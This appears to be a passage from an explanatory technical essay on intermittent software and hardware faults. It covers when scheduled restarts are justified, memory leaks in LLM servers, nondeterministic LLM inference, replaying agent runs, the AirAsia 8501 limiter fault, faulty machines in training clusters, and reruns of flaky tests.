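
Regular reboots would have kept the error small until the new software arrived.

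| Reboot every | Largest shift | Share of the range gate | Downtime per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 7 m | 2.5% | 24–36 minutes |
| 4 hours | 27 m | 10% | 6–9 minutes |
| 8 hours | 55 m | 20% | 3–4.5 minutes |
| 20 hours | 137 m | 50% | 1.2–1.8 minutes |

If the crews had rebooted every four hours, the shift would never have exceeded a fifth of what it takes to lose a target, and the battery would have been down for about 0.5% of the day. The Army accepted far longer interruptions to change the Patriot's software. It made six changes during the conflict, and each installation took a battery out of service for at least one to two hours, as much downtime as one to three weeks of rebooting every four hours. Six batteries protected the airfields and port at Dhahran, so the crews could also have taken turns rebooting.

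Trivedi and Vaidyanathan suggest that the warning should have told troops to reboot every eight hours. That would have halved the downtime but left less margin if a crew was late. Neither schedule would have guaranteed an interception, but with either one the battery could have tracked the missile. The instruction could have gone out in the message of 21 February, with no need to fly anything to Saudi Arabia.

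### Slow and fast leaks in model servers

Model servers often run for weeks, so they are a natural place to look for ageing. In *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, Cotroneo and Cukic (2026) tested servers built on vLLM, a popular open-source engine for running language models, and on PyTorch, a general machine-learning library. Some of the vLLM servers ran inside Triton, Nvidia's server program. All the servers ran the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Each of the six runs lasted 36 hours, under a steady stream of simulated requests.

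Memory readings taken seconds apart are almost identical, so a simple statistical test can mistake slow random drift for a trend. Cotroneo and Cukic used a Mann–Kendall test corrected for this similarity. The test checks whether later readings tend to be higher than earlier ones. They accepted a trend only if the test found one and the 95% confidence interval for the estimated slope excluded zero. Because they ran about 200 tests, they also limited the expected share of false alarms to 10%.

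The main memory that belonged only to the server process grew in every run.

| Server | Growth per hour | Growth over 30 days at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, new engine | 1.8 KB | 1 MB |
| vLLM, new engine, inside Triton | 5.9 KB | 4 MB |
| vLLM, old engine | 13 KB | 9 MB |
| PyTorch, overloaded | 31 KB | 22 MB |
| PyTorch, lightly loaded | 103 KB | 74 MB |
| vLLM, old engine, inside Triton | 157 KB | 110 MB |

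Memory use on the graphics chips showed no significant trend, and response times hardly changed. Even the worst server would take about nine months to leak a gigabyte, so a nightly restart would be pointless for a leak like this. Cotroneo and Cukic also see no operational concern over a month. But they ran each configuration only once, for 36 hours, which is too short to reveal slower effects. The worst server's memory use also grew in sudden jumps of several megabytes, which makes its future growth harder to predict.

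The PyTorch server leaked more under a light load than when overloaded, which suggests that the leak depends on running time rather than the number of requests. Restarting after a fixed number of requests, as Apache does, could therefore come too late when traffic is light.

The same engine can leak much faster in another configuration. *Heaps do lie* (Felardos, 2026) describes a vLLM server at the French AI company Mistral that leaked 400 megabytes a minute, about 150,000 times the worst rate in the table, and ran out of memory within hours. The leak appeared in testing before release, and only when one group of servers processed the prompts and passed its cached computations to another group, which generated the answers.

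Restarting every hour might have kept the service going, but the team looked for the cause. Ordinary memory profilers found nothing, because the leak was outside the memory they tracked. The engineers then logged the program's direct requests to the operating system for memory and used a debugger to find the code making them. That code belonged to UCX, a communication library that was intercepting all such requests to speed up data transfers. The server didn't need this feature, and turning it off with one setting stopped the leak without slowing the server.

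A team that often releases new code may be regularly restarting a leaking program without meaning to, because a release normally restarts the program. 37signals' *My adventures hunting down a Ruby memory leak* describes a leak in the company's email service, HEY, that appeared mostly at weekends, when the company rarely released code. The weekday releases had probably been clearing the leaked memory. A team that releases every day might first notice such a leak over a long holiday.

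### Ageing in applications written by language models

Code from a language model can pass all its tests and still leak memory, because the tests finish in minutes. For *Investigating Software Aging in LLM-Generated Software Systems*, Santos, Andrade and Natella (2025) had Bolt, an AI coding platform, write four small web applications and kept each under load for 50 hours. Memory use rose in all four, by between 2 and 38 megabytes an hour. At 38 megabytes an hour, an application for storing card details would fill the test machine's 16 gigabytes in a little over two weeks.

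A larger follow-up, *Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2026), tested the same four kinds of application, each written in JavaScript by Bolt, in Python by ChatGPT and in Rust by Gemini. Over 48 hours, memory use rose significantly in 11 of the 12 programs, by 1.3 to 4.4 megabytes an hour. Memory use in Bolt's card application grew at a twentieth of the rate found in the earlier study. The later test left ten times as long between requests, which may explain some of the difference. An operator therefore has to measure memory growth in their own program under its actual load.

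Both studies measured memory use across the whole machine, so some of the growth may come from the operating system. The follow-up also looked for possible causes in the code, and restarting the program would not clear all of them.

| Application | What can build up | Would restarting the program clear it? |
|---|---|---|
| Card manager (Python and Rust) | Phone and card numbers held in memory, with no limit | Yes, but this would also delete users' data unless a copy exists elsewhere |
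| Uptime checker (JavaScript and Python) | Database records that the program never deletes | No |
| Image converter (JavaScript) | Temporary files left behind by failed conversions | No |
| Process monitor (JavaScript) | External commands that hang, with no time limit | Only if the restart also ends those commands |

Code written by people can degrade in this way too. The researchers also tested three open-source Python programs, written by people, that did similar jobs, and their memory use grew 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as that of ChatGPT's versions. The programs were not exact equivalents, so this doesn't show that people write leakier code, but it gives no reason to restart AI-written programs more often than others.

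### Four conditions for a scheduled restart

A scheduled restart is acceptable if the operator can write down how the system degrades, how often to restart it, what to keep measuring, and who will repair the fault and by when. For the server with the 50-megabyte leak, the record might look like this.

| Condition | Example |
|---|---|
| Known mechanism | A cache never deletes old entries, so memory use grows by 50 MB an hour |
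| Stated interval | Restart every 5 days, half the time it takes to run out of memory |
| Continued measurement | Record memory use every hour, and alert someone if it grows by more than 75 MB an hour |
| Owner and date for the repair | A named engineer will limit the size of the cache by 31 January |

By 21 February 1991, the Patriot Project Office knew why the error grew as the system ran and had a fix on its way. But it had not told crews how often to restart the system, and the American batteries had no recorders to show how large the error had become.

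An operator who knows the mechanism can tell whether a restart will clear what has built up, and whether to schedule restarts by hours or by requests. If the cache grows with each request, twice the traffic would double the leak to 100 megabytes an hour, and the server would run out of memory just as its restart was due. The alert at 75 leaves time to restart early. Some clusters use recent measurements instead of a fixed interval to estimate when each machine needs a restart.

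The operator should also stagger the restarts. If a group of the Nvidia servers that develop a fault after about 66 days all start at the same time, they could all fail within hours of one another.

Operators need to keep measuring because scheduled restarts hide how long the system would have lasted. After a planned restart at 120 hours, the operator knows only that the system can run for at least 120 hours. Recording memory use just before each restart recovers some of this information. If there are several copies of the system, the operator can let one run past its usual restart time and watch it closely. A planned restart is also a good time to save a full copy of memory for whoever is repairing the fault, because users are not waiting for the service to recover from a failure.

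The operator needs to assign the repair to someone and set a deadline, because scheduled restarts that work remove most of the pressure to fix the fault. If the operator can't make the repair, for example because another company owns the code, the deadline should be for checking whether that company has released a corrected version and, if it has, for measuring the leak again.

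## Reproducing the failure after service is back

Once service is back, engineers can look for the fault on a copy of the system, with no users waiting. If the saved record suggests several causes, the best way to choose between them is to rerun the failed task, changing one thing at a time. Suppose an agent refunded the wrong order, and the possible causes are a note in its memory, an out-of-date tool result and new instructions. If the engineers remove only the note and the agent then refunds the right order, the note probably played a part. If they change all three at once, they won't know which change helped.

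To test a suspected cause, engineers need a record that lets them restart the run from a point before the failure and change only that cause. They also need to see the failure return when they change nothing, because otherwise a success after a change may be luck. Reproducing the failure can take patience, as Pathfinder's engineers found in the laboratory.

### Rerunning a program under altered conditions

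*Rx* (Qin, Tucek and colleagues, 2005) automated this kind of test for server programs. The system saves a copy of the program's memory several times a second. After a crash, it goes back to a recent copy and reruns the program under different conditions, without altering the program itself. For example, it can add unused space on either side of each block of memory the program requests. If the program then writes past the end of a block, the stray data lands in the unused space and does no harm.

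| Change for the second run | Fault it can avoid | Server that recovered this way |
|---|---|---|
| Leave unused space around new blocks of memory | Writing past the end of a block | Squid, a web cache |
| Fill new memory with zeros | Reading memory before setting it | Squid, with an injected fault |
| Wait before reusing freed memory | Freeing a block twice, or using it after freeing it | CVS, a version-control server, and Squid with another injected fault |
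| Change the timing of threads | Race condition | MySQL |
| Drop a user's request | A fault that this request triggers | Apache |

Rx recovered from all six faults. Restarting the whole program failed for the five deterministic ones, because the client resent the same request and the server crashed again. The Michigan researchers would probably have classed these bugs as failing under any conditions, but Qin and colleagues define conditions more broadly, to include how the system allocates memory.

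The change that prevents the failure is also a clue to its cause. If extra space doesn't prevent the crash but filling memory with zeros does, the program is probably reading memory that it never set. Rx may apply several changes at once to recover faster, which weakens the clue. An engineer can then repeat the run with each change alone.

A plain restart avoided MySQL's race condition 40% of the time, so one success after a change of timing would have been weak evidence that the change worked. Qin and colleagues ran the experiment 20 times, and the race never recurred after Rx changed the timing. If the change had made no difference, the chance of 20 successes in a row would have been about one in 90 million.

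When Rx saved MySQL's memory too often, the race disappeared from normal running, and the researchers had to save less often to study it.

### Why a language model may not repeat itself

A language model gives each possible next token a probability. At *temperature* zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same text. In practice it often doesn't, because computers round as they add, and the order of addition can change the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ equals 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) equals 0.1.

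A model server handles many users' requests together in a *batch*, and its code divides up long sums differently for different batch sizes. The same request can therefore get slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet hours. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the software picks, and the rest of the output may then differ.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the AI company Thinking Machines, measured how much a model's answers vary when the same prompt is repeated at temperature zero. The company sent Qwen3-235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

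The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, which engineers call *batch invariance*. With this change, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test with the much smaller Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the normal software and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. Improving one component cut this to 42 seconds.

Agents have more chances to diverge because each action affects what they see next. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) stopped coding agents partway through a task, rebuilt their workspace and let the same model continue from the same history at temperature zero. The continuations departed from the original run 90–96% of the time with one model and about half the time with another. The models differed in both size and how their weights were compressed, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered. No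 continuation changed the final outcome, but the agents solved at most 3% of their tasks, so there were few successes that a continuation could have turned into failures.

### What serving software now offers

Two widely used open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, now have a setting for repeatable output. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a mode, still in beta, that works on many Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes how SGLang can repeat answers even above temperature zero by fixing the *seed*, the number that determines the random choices.

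The slowdown from deterministic inference varies widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average of 34%. In *Detent* (2026), Xin, Feng and colleagues found much larger slowdowns with two bigger models, each spread over four chips. Their own system keeps most of the fast code and holds constant only the choices that would otherwise depend on the batch.

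| Software | Time per output token, compared with normal settings |
|---|---|
| SGLang's repeatable mode | 1.6–6.3 times |
| vLLM's repeatable mode | 2.8–10.3 times |
| Detent | 1.04–1.17 times |

Until such fast versions are common, it makes sense to run repeatable mode on a separate server used for investigation. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a test in which one request that needed repeatable output cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%.

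Turning the mode on after a failure makes new runs agree with one another, but they may not agree on the answer that caused the trouble, because the mode adds numbers in a different order from the server that failed. Xin and colleagues found that a change in load alone altered SGLang's answers to 33 of 1,319 school maths problems. Most failures will probably still occur with the mode on, but one that depended on a near-tie between two tokens may not.

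An operator who runs their own server can try to recreate the original conditions. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) got identical results from unmodified software by fixing the type of chip, the software versions, the number format, how the model was divided among chips, and the batch size. The text of the other requests made no difference, so a log of batch sizes need not include other users' messages. Results still varied for some models with compressed weights, because their code added numbers in whatever order they arrived.

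On a busy server, controlling the batch size may not be enough to reproduce the failure, because the scheduler and the cache also affect what the chips compute (*Vosti*, 2026). People who use a model through a company's service can't control any of these, and Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that some current models don't accept a temperature setting. For image generators, *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found no tested equivalent of batch invariance.

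### Playing back an agent's record

Engineers can avoid much of this problem by reusing recorded responses for the part of the run they want to keep fixed, instead of calling the model again. A record-and-replay tool stores every request the harness sends to a model or a tool, along with the response. During replay, the harness runs as usual but receives the stored responses up to a chosen step, after which the agent continues live.

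In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of reproducing a failure, using 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems on web tasks. Replaying the recorded steps up to the one where annotators had located the failure reproduced it in 81% of attempts, compared with 68% for running the whole task again. The gain was about 10 percentage points when there were only two or three steps to replay, as in most cases, and 26 points when there were nine or more.

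Tool results have to come from the record too. In one of these replays, a live request to Wikipedia failed with a "too many requests" error where the original had succeeded, so the agent no longer faced the same situation. The failure itself may also have changed the data. If an agent wrongly refunded an order and an engineer reruns it against the live database, the agent may find the order already refunded and stop, which makes the failure seem to have gone away. Worse, a live tool might send the refund again.

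A replay can differ from the original run even when it doesn't call a model. For *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched the originals exactly. When they also reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 did. Most of the mismatches that the reset removed were only differences in the expiry times of login tokens, and the final databases agreed. But a live agent might react to the different text, so the generator's state belongs in the record.

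Recorded results stop being valid once the agent does something new. When Gonuguntla switched to a different model early in a run, the next action differed in about three quarters of cases, and only 3–8% of the remaining recorded steps still applied. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) therefore recommends an explicit rule for requests that don't match the record. A good rule is to send them to an isolated copy of the service, restored to its state at that point in the run. If there is no such copy, the replay should stop, because the next stored answer would be a response to a different request.

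To test a repair, engineers have to run the repaired part rather than replay its old result. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) describe an agent that was asked to sell about $1,000 worth of shares and instead sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Their software replays the model's faulty order in a test environment but runs the selling tool with its new code. The test passes if the new code blocks the order. If the test also replayed the selling tool's old result, it would fail even after a correct repair, because the new code would never run. Chawla and Koul tried this on six short incidents with simulated models, so we don't yet know how well it works on long runs.

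### When only failure rates can be compared

Many failures come back on some runs and not on others, even with a good record of the failure, so a single rerun is weak evidence in either direction. Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful tasks three times each, with nothing changed, and 39 failed at least once. They also describe a rerun that succeeded by luck on a task asking how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. None of the runs found the weather data, but one guessed 30% from general knowledge and the grader accepted it.

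Engineers can still compare how often the failure occurs. To find out whether something in an agent's history contributes to it, they can do the following:

1. Decide what counts as the failure and how many runs to make.
2. Prepare two starting points with the same task, files, tools and model. One has the saved context from just before the failure, and the other has a clean context.
3. Run each the same number of times, restoring the workspace before every run. Alternate between the two, so that a busy hour or an unannounced model update affects both.
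4. Count the failures, leaving out the original one, since it was the reason for the test.

Suppose the agent fails in 3 of 10 runs with the saved context and in none of 10 with the clean one. If the context made no difference, the three failures would be scattered at random among the 20 runs. The chance that all three would fall in the first group is

(10/20) × (9/19) × (8/18) ≈ 0.11

This is the one-sided probability from Fisher's exact test, the chance of a result at least this lopsided if the two starting points are equally likely to fail.

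| Failures with saved context | Failures with clean context | One-sided probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.11 |
| 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.04 |
| 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0.01 |
| 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0.12 |

The first and third rows have the same failure rates, but only the third is strong evidence. Ten runs of each are often too few. If the true failure rates are 30% and zero, the p-value falls below 0.05 only 35% of the time with ten runs of each, and 76% of the time with 20.

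The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. At temperature zero on a batch-invariant server, with tool results replayed from the record, 20 runs are identical and count as one. In that case, engineers should use the agent's normal temperature and give each run a different seed.

If the two rates are similar, the main cause is probably the instructions, the tools or the model rather than the history. If runs with the saved context fail much more often, the engineers can narrow the search by removing half of the history and testing again, much as Rx drops half of the recent requests to find the one that crashes a server. This takes many runs, because each halving needs its own set. The results can also be misleading if the failure needs two mistakes together, since removing either one prevents the failure and makes that mistake look like the whole cause.

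Engineers can use the same comparison to test a proposed correction. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) restore a failed run to the moment before a chosen step, replace one action and let the agent continue, five times in all. They repeat this with the agent's original action as a placebo, and subtract the placebo's success rate from that of the corrected runs. Corrections from the best of 13 models raised the success rate by an average of 51 percentage points over 62 failures. Five runs of each are enough for an average over many failures but not for judging one incident. If three corrected runs succeeded and no placebo runs did, the probability of all three successes falling among the corrected runs by chance would be 0.08.

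Shah reruns an agent many times from each step to find where it went wrong. Rerunning from an early step gives the agent a new chance at every later decision, so even a harmless early step can seem important. Shah therefore looks for the latest step from which a rerun still changes the failure rate. If a malicious message tricks an agent into paying a refund, this should be the step where the agent decides to pay, before the payment itself.

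### Loss spikes in training

Developers of large models face the same problem during training. The *loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, sometimes jumps suddenly. In 2022, the team that trained PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model, reported about 20 such spikes. Each time, they restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before the spike and skipped a few hundred batches of data, and the spike did not return.

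The combination of the skipped data and the model's state at that moment apparently triggered the spike, because no spike occurred when the team trained on the same data from a different checkpoint. Skipping the data was enough to continue training, but it didn't explain why the model was vulnerable.

Later work found causes in both the training settings and the data. In 2023, Google researchers reproduced some kinds of instability in much smaller models by raising the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. Studying the problem then took far less computing power. The developers of the open model OLMo 2 found that batches with spikes often contained long repeated strings, and they filtered out such text.

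Rounding can cause failures in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers. One program usually generates the answers and another calculates the updates, and the two may round differently. Thinking Machines found that the model's scores collapsed partway through a run with ordinary software, but not when both programs gave identical results. Xin and colleagues report the same contrast. Each comparison had only one run per setting, so the difference in outcomes alone proves little. Stronger evidence comes from Thinking Machines' failed run, where the mismatch between the two programs jumped at about the time the scores fell.

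## Telling whether the fault is gone

Rerunning the failed task after a repair is a weak test of an intermittent fault, because the task might well have succeeded without the repair. A long enough period of normal use without the failure is better evidence. To judge how long is enough, engineers need to know how often the failure happened before the repair. In 2014, the people maintaining one Airbus A320 had only an incomplete record of this.

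### AirAsia flight 8501

On 28 December 2014, an Indonesia AirAsia A320 flying from Surabaya to Singapore crashed into the sea, killing all 162 people on board. *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2015), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, traces the events back to cracked solder in the rudder travel limiter, which stops the rudder from moving far enough at high speed to overload the plane's structure. Repeated heating and cooling had cracked the solder in both of the limiter's channels. The cracks broke the electrical connection only some of the time, so the fault came and went.

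The airline's records for the year contain 23 limiter faults.

| Period in 2014 | Recorded faults |
|---|---|
| January–September | 7 |
| October | 2 |
| November | 5 |
| 1–27 December | 9 |

Maintenance staff usually responded by resetting one or both of the computers that control the limiter and running a built-in test, which passed. Under the troubleshooting manual, they were supposed to replace the limiter's electronic module if the problem persisted, but each time the test passed, the problem seemed to be gone.

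On 19 December, the limiter failed 22 times during two flights, and the airline's reporting system logged them as a single event. Staff entered the repeated defect in the log of unfinished repairs, ran the test, and closed the entry the same day. The flight recorder shows that the fault recurred on the 20th.

On 25 December, the plane returned to its parking position twice because of the warning. The first time, an engineer reset both computers by pulling their circuit breakers and pushing them back in. The captain asked whether he could do the same if the problem came back, and the engineer said he could whenever the cockpit display showed that instruction. The display's procedure for this warning uses two push-buttons and doesn't include the breakers. When the warning came back, another breaker reset didn't clear it, so the engineer replaced one of the computers.

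A workshop examined the removed computer, reported "fault not confirmed", and returned it to service in January, after the crash. That result makes sense if the computer was working and the fault was elsewhere. Evidence of this had already appeared on 27 December, when the warning came back with a different computer installed. Staff reset the computers again, and the test passed again.

The next day, with the same captain in command, the limiter failed four times within 15 minutes. The crew followed the procedure shown on the display after the first three. After the fourth, the flight recorder recorded the same pattern as it had during the breaker reset on the ground. Three separate causes then contributed to the crash.

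| Cause | What happened | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The fault | The limiter failed repeatedly | Distracting warnings, but the autopilot still worked and the flight could continue safely |
| The reset | Both computers lost power, probably because a pilot reset their breakers | The autopilot disconnected, the plane lost some of its automatic protections, and the rudder moved 2°, which made the plane roll left |
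| The crew's handling | Neither pilot corrected the roll for nine seconds; the copilot then pulled the nose up, and the captain's instructions were ambiguous | A steep climb, followed by a stall that lasted until the plane hit the water |

The limiter fault alone would not have brought the plane down. Even after the reset, a pilot who levelled the wings promptly could probably have kept flying by hand. The captain had seen the reset only on the ground, where nobody was relying on the autopilot. The plane's handbook listed the computers that crews could reset in flight, and these breakers were not on the list. The handbook also seemed to allow other resets if the crew "fully understand the consequences", which KNKT considered ambiguous.

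### How long to wait

Suppose an unrepaired fault causes a failure once every *m* days on average, at random and at a steady rate. Divide a wait of *t* days into *n* short intervals, each with a failure probability of *t*/(*nm*). The chance of getting through all of them without a failure is (1 − *t*/(*nm*))^*n*, which approaches *e*^(−*t*/*m*) as the intervals get shorter. For 95% confidence, that chance should be no more than 5%:

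*e*^(−*t*/*m*) ≤ 0.05, so *t* ≥ *m* ln 20 ≈ 3*m*

The operator should wait about three times the average gap between failures before closing the entry. Pilots reported the limiter fault nine times in the first 27 days of December, an average of once every three days, so the wait should have been about nine days. The staff closed the entry within hours. At one failure every three days, an unrepaired fault has an 85% chance of causing no failures for 12 hours.

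On 19 December, the staff had only four of those nine reports, and an average based on so few failures is uncertain. To allow for this, suppose there were *k* failures in the *T* days before the repair and none in the *t* days after it. If the repair changed nothing, each failure was equally likely to fall anywhere in the combined period, so the chance that all of them came before the repair is (*T*/(*T* + *t*))^*k*. Setting this to 5% gives *t* = *T*(20^(1/*k*) − 1).

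| Failures before the repair | Quiet time needed, in average gaps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19 |
| 2 | 6.9 |
| 4 | 4.5 |
| 9 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 3.2 |

With four reports in 19 days, the staff should have waited 21 days. With nine reports in 27 days, the wait is 11 days, close to what the simple rule gives.

Both calculations assume a steady rate, but the limiter was failing more and more often. The average gap for the whole year was 16 days, which would mean waiting 47 days. Recent gaps are a better guide, although including older ones when a fault is getting worse only makes the wait longer than necessary. Bursts are more dangerous because they can make the wait too short. If the staff had treated the 22 failures on 19 December as independent, the average gap would have been so short that a quiet night might have seemed enough to show the fault was gone. For this calculation, a burst should count as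 one failure.

The wait also has to include the conditions that cause the failure. A server that nobody uses over a holiday has barely been tested, so it may be better to count requests or operating hours than days. For an ageing fault, the system has to run without a restart for longer than it used to run before failing. If a leak used to crash a server after ten days, nine days without a crash don't show that the leak is fixed.

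The chance that the fault is gone also depends on how likely the repair was to work, so a 95% confidence level isn't a 95% chance that the fault is gone. If the operator gave the repair an even chance of working, a quiet period of 3*m* leaves about a 5% chance that the fault is still there. If the operator gave it only a 10% chance, that figure is 31%. Resetting a computer can't mend solder, so even a long quiet period after a reset should not have reassured anyone who knew the fault was in the solder.

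### Counting recurrences

The airline had a rule for repetitive defects, which kept a case open until seven days had passed without a recurrence. This was fairly sensible, since a fault that recurs every three days on average has only about a 10% chance of going a week without recurring. But a defect counted as repetitive only if it came back within a few flights or if several repairs in three days had failed to clear it. The staff took each passed test as proof that the defect was cleared, so when it came back they treated it as a new defect.

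They also didn't hear about every failure. The flight recorder shows the fault on seven flights on 22 and 23 December, but the pilots didn't report it on any of them. The plane produced its own fault report after each flight, but staff who acted on that report alone didn't have to log their work. The next maintenance station might repeat a reset without knowing that anyone had tried it.

A better record starts with a *signature*, a short description that stays the same each time a failure recurs. The limiter faults appeared under three warning messages, which the airline recorded 11, 3 and 9 times. Anyone who counted each message separately would have seen three smaller problems. For a crashed program, the signature can be the error message and the list of functions that were running, without details that change each time, such as the date. For an agent that fails without an error message,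 it might be the tool involved and the kind of mistake. A signature such as "timeout" is too broad because it could cover a dozen unrelated faults.

Every restart should have its own log entry, even if it was automatic and worked. The entry should include the time, the machine, the software version, the signature and any other change made during the restart, such as an update.

Someone then has to count the entries across all machines and shifts. If 20 servers each fail once every 60 days, each one looks reliable, but the group averages a failure every three days. Sorting the entries by machine and by date also helps locate the fault. Failures that stay with one machine whatever it runs suggest bad hardware, while failures that begin on every machine after an update suggest bad software.

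Finally, the count needs a threshold that triggers an investigation. Unlike a limit on automatic restarts, this threshold can leave the system running. For example, three failures with the same signature within 30 days could open a case that a passed test can't close. The limiter's failures would have reached this threshold on 10 November, 48 days before the crash. Such a rule is easy to choose in hindsight, but this one would cause few false alarms. A failure that occurs at random once every 60 days on average would occur three or more times in only about 1.4% of 30-day periods.

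### Faulty machines in AI training clusters

Companies that train large AI models have the same problem on a much larger scale. A training job may use thousands of chips, and if one fails, the whole job usually stops and restarts from a checkpoint. A faulty machine that passes its health checks becomes available again as soon as it crashes a job, so the scheduler may assign it another job.

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, describe how Meta looked for such machines, which they call *lemon nodes*, in two clusters with 24,000 chips in total. In one case, a job on 1,024 chips failed and restarted 35 times, pushing out other jobs 548 times. The researchers counted several signals for each machine over 28 days:

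- different hardware error codes
- repair tickets
- times the machine went out of service
- failures of jobs running on that machine alone
- failures it caused in jobs spread over several machines
- jobs whose users had asked to avoid the machine.

Thresholds set by hand identified 40 faulty machines. Users' requests were a poor guide to which machines were faulty. In the larger cluster, the faulty machines made up 1.2% of the total but were involved in 13% of daily jobs. At that rate, a job that needs 64 machines chosen at random has a 54% chance of getting at least one faulty machine.

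After Meta began detecting lemon nodes, the share of large jobs that failed fell from 14% to 4%. Some of the improvement may have had other causes, because the clusters' overall failure rates varied widely during the year. Kokolis and colleagues also found that adding a health check tended to raise the recorded failure rate, because it revealed failures that nobody had been counting. A rising count after such a change doesn't necessarily mean the machines are getting worse.

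*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system used by the company behind TikTok. The system removes a machine immediately if a check finds a missing chip or a failed disk. Because network problems often clear up by themselves, it waits for repeated alerts, such as two within five minutes, before acting on them. If the cause of a failure is unclear, it stops the job, runs tests and works through a series of steps. The table shows how often each step resolved a failure in 19 large training jobs.

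| Step | When the system takes it | Failures resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a machine and restart | A live check identifies the machine | 32.5% |
| Restart without removing anything | All the tests pass | 22.7% |
| Return to earlier code | The job fails again | 9.2% |
| Rerun the job on small groups of machines | The job still fails | 1.2% |

The second step treats a failure as transient if every test passes, but the tests miss some faults. Wan and colleagues report that Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only 70% of the chips that were silently producing wrong results. If half of the suspected machines have this fault and the tool never flags a healthy one, a machine that passes still has a 23% chance of being faulty.

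The third step has a similar weakness. If the job restarts successfully with the earlier code, the system attributes the failure to the newer code. This is reasonable when the failure happens at every start. But if it happens only every few days, the job would probably have restarted successfully with the newer code too, so the engineers should apply the waiting rule before they blame the code.

The last step finds a faulty machine with two rounds of tests. Suppose there are 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, and number 13 is bad. In the first round, the system divides them into six groups of four consecutive numbers, and the group with machines 12 to 15 fails. In the second, it groups machines whose numbers leave the same remainder when divided by six, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 fails. Only machine 13 is in both failing groups. The method needs the failure to appear in both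 rounds. It also assumes that only one machine is bad, which the researchers say is usually true for this kind of fault.

When a job hangs, ByteDance may remove a whole group of about eight machines, even though usually only one or two are faulty. After one such hang, the system replaced six machines and restarted the training. Engineers tested the removed machines for several days and found defective chips in two. Removing a few healthy machines has little effect on a cluster this large, and taking out the whole group lets engineers look for the fault while the job continues.

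With this system, a three-month job on 9,600 chips spent up to 97% of its time on productive training. That is a good result, but it measures how quickly the job recovers, not whether the faults are gone. A job that failed every hour and lost 90 seconds each time would still spend 97.5% of its time on productive training.

### What reruns of flaky tests hide

Software developers use a small version of the restart every day when they rerun a *flaky* test, one that sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *An Empirical Study of Flaky Tests in Python* (2021) describes the most common response as rerunning a failed test several times and accepting a single pass, and warns that this may hide problems that developers should fix.

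Suppose a new race condition in the product makes a test fail 30% of the time, and the developers' software reruns failed tests up to three times. The chance that at least one rerun passes is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, so the software will almost always label the failure flaky even though the product is at fault. One developer interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) complained that with reruns "you can ignore actual problems".

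Ignoring flaky tests altogether would be worse than rerunning them. *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) cites an analysis of nine months of failures in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Ignoring every failure of a test known to be flaky would have caused developers to miss 76% of the real faults that new code had introduced. This figure shows that an unreliable test can still find real faults, though it doesn't measure what reruns hide.

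Reruns also miss many flaky tests. The same paper cites a study in which the rerun feature of Maven, a tool for building software, confirmed only 23% of flaky failures as flaky, because a flaky test can keep failing for a while. According to *Practical Flaky Test Prediction using Common Code Evolution and Test History Data* (2023), it takes at least 100 reruns on average to find half of the flaky tests in a collection. *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures* (2023), another study of Chromium, points out that no number of reruns can guarantee that a test isn't flaky.

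Matching failure signatures can replace some of the reruns. *Just-in-Time Flaky Test Detection via Abstracted Failure Symptom Matching* (2023) describes a method of comparing the error messages and function lists of new failures with those of known flaky ones. In a trial on SAP HANA, a large commercial database, at least 96% of the failures that the method labelled flaky were flaky, and it used about 62% less machine time than rerunning the tests. Up to 40 of every 1,000 failures it dismissed as flaky could be real, so developers should keep counting them. If a signature that used to appear once a month starts appearing every day, someone should investigate it, even if every rerun passes.
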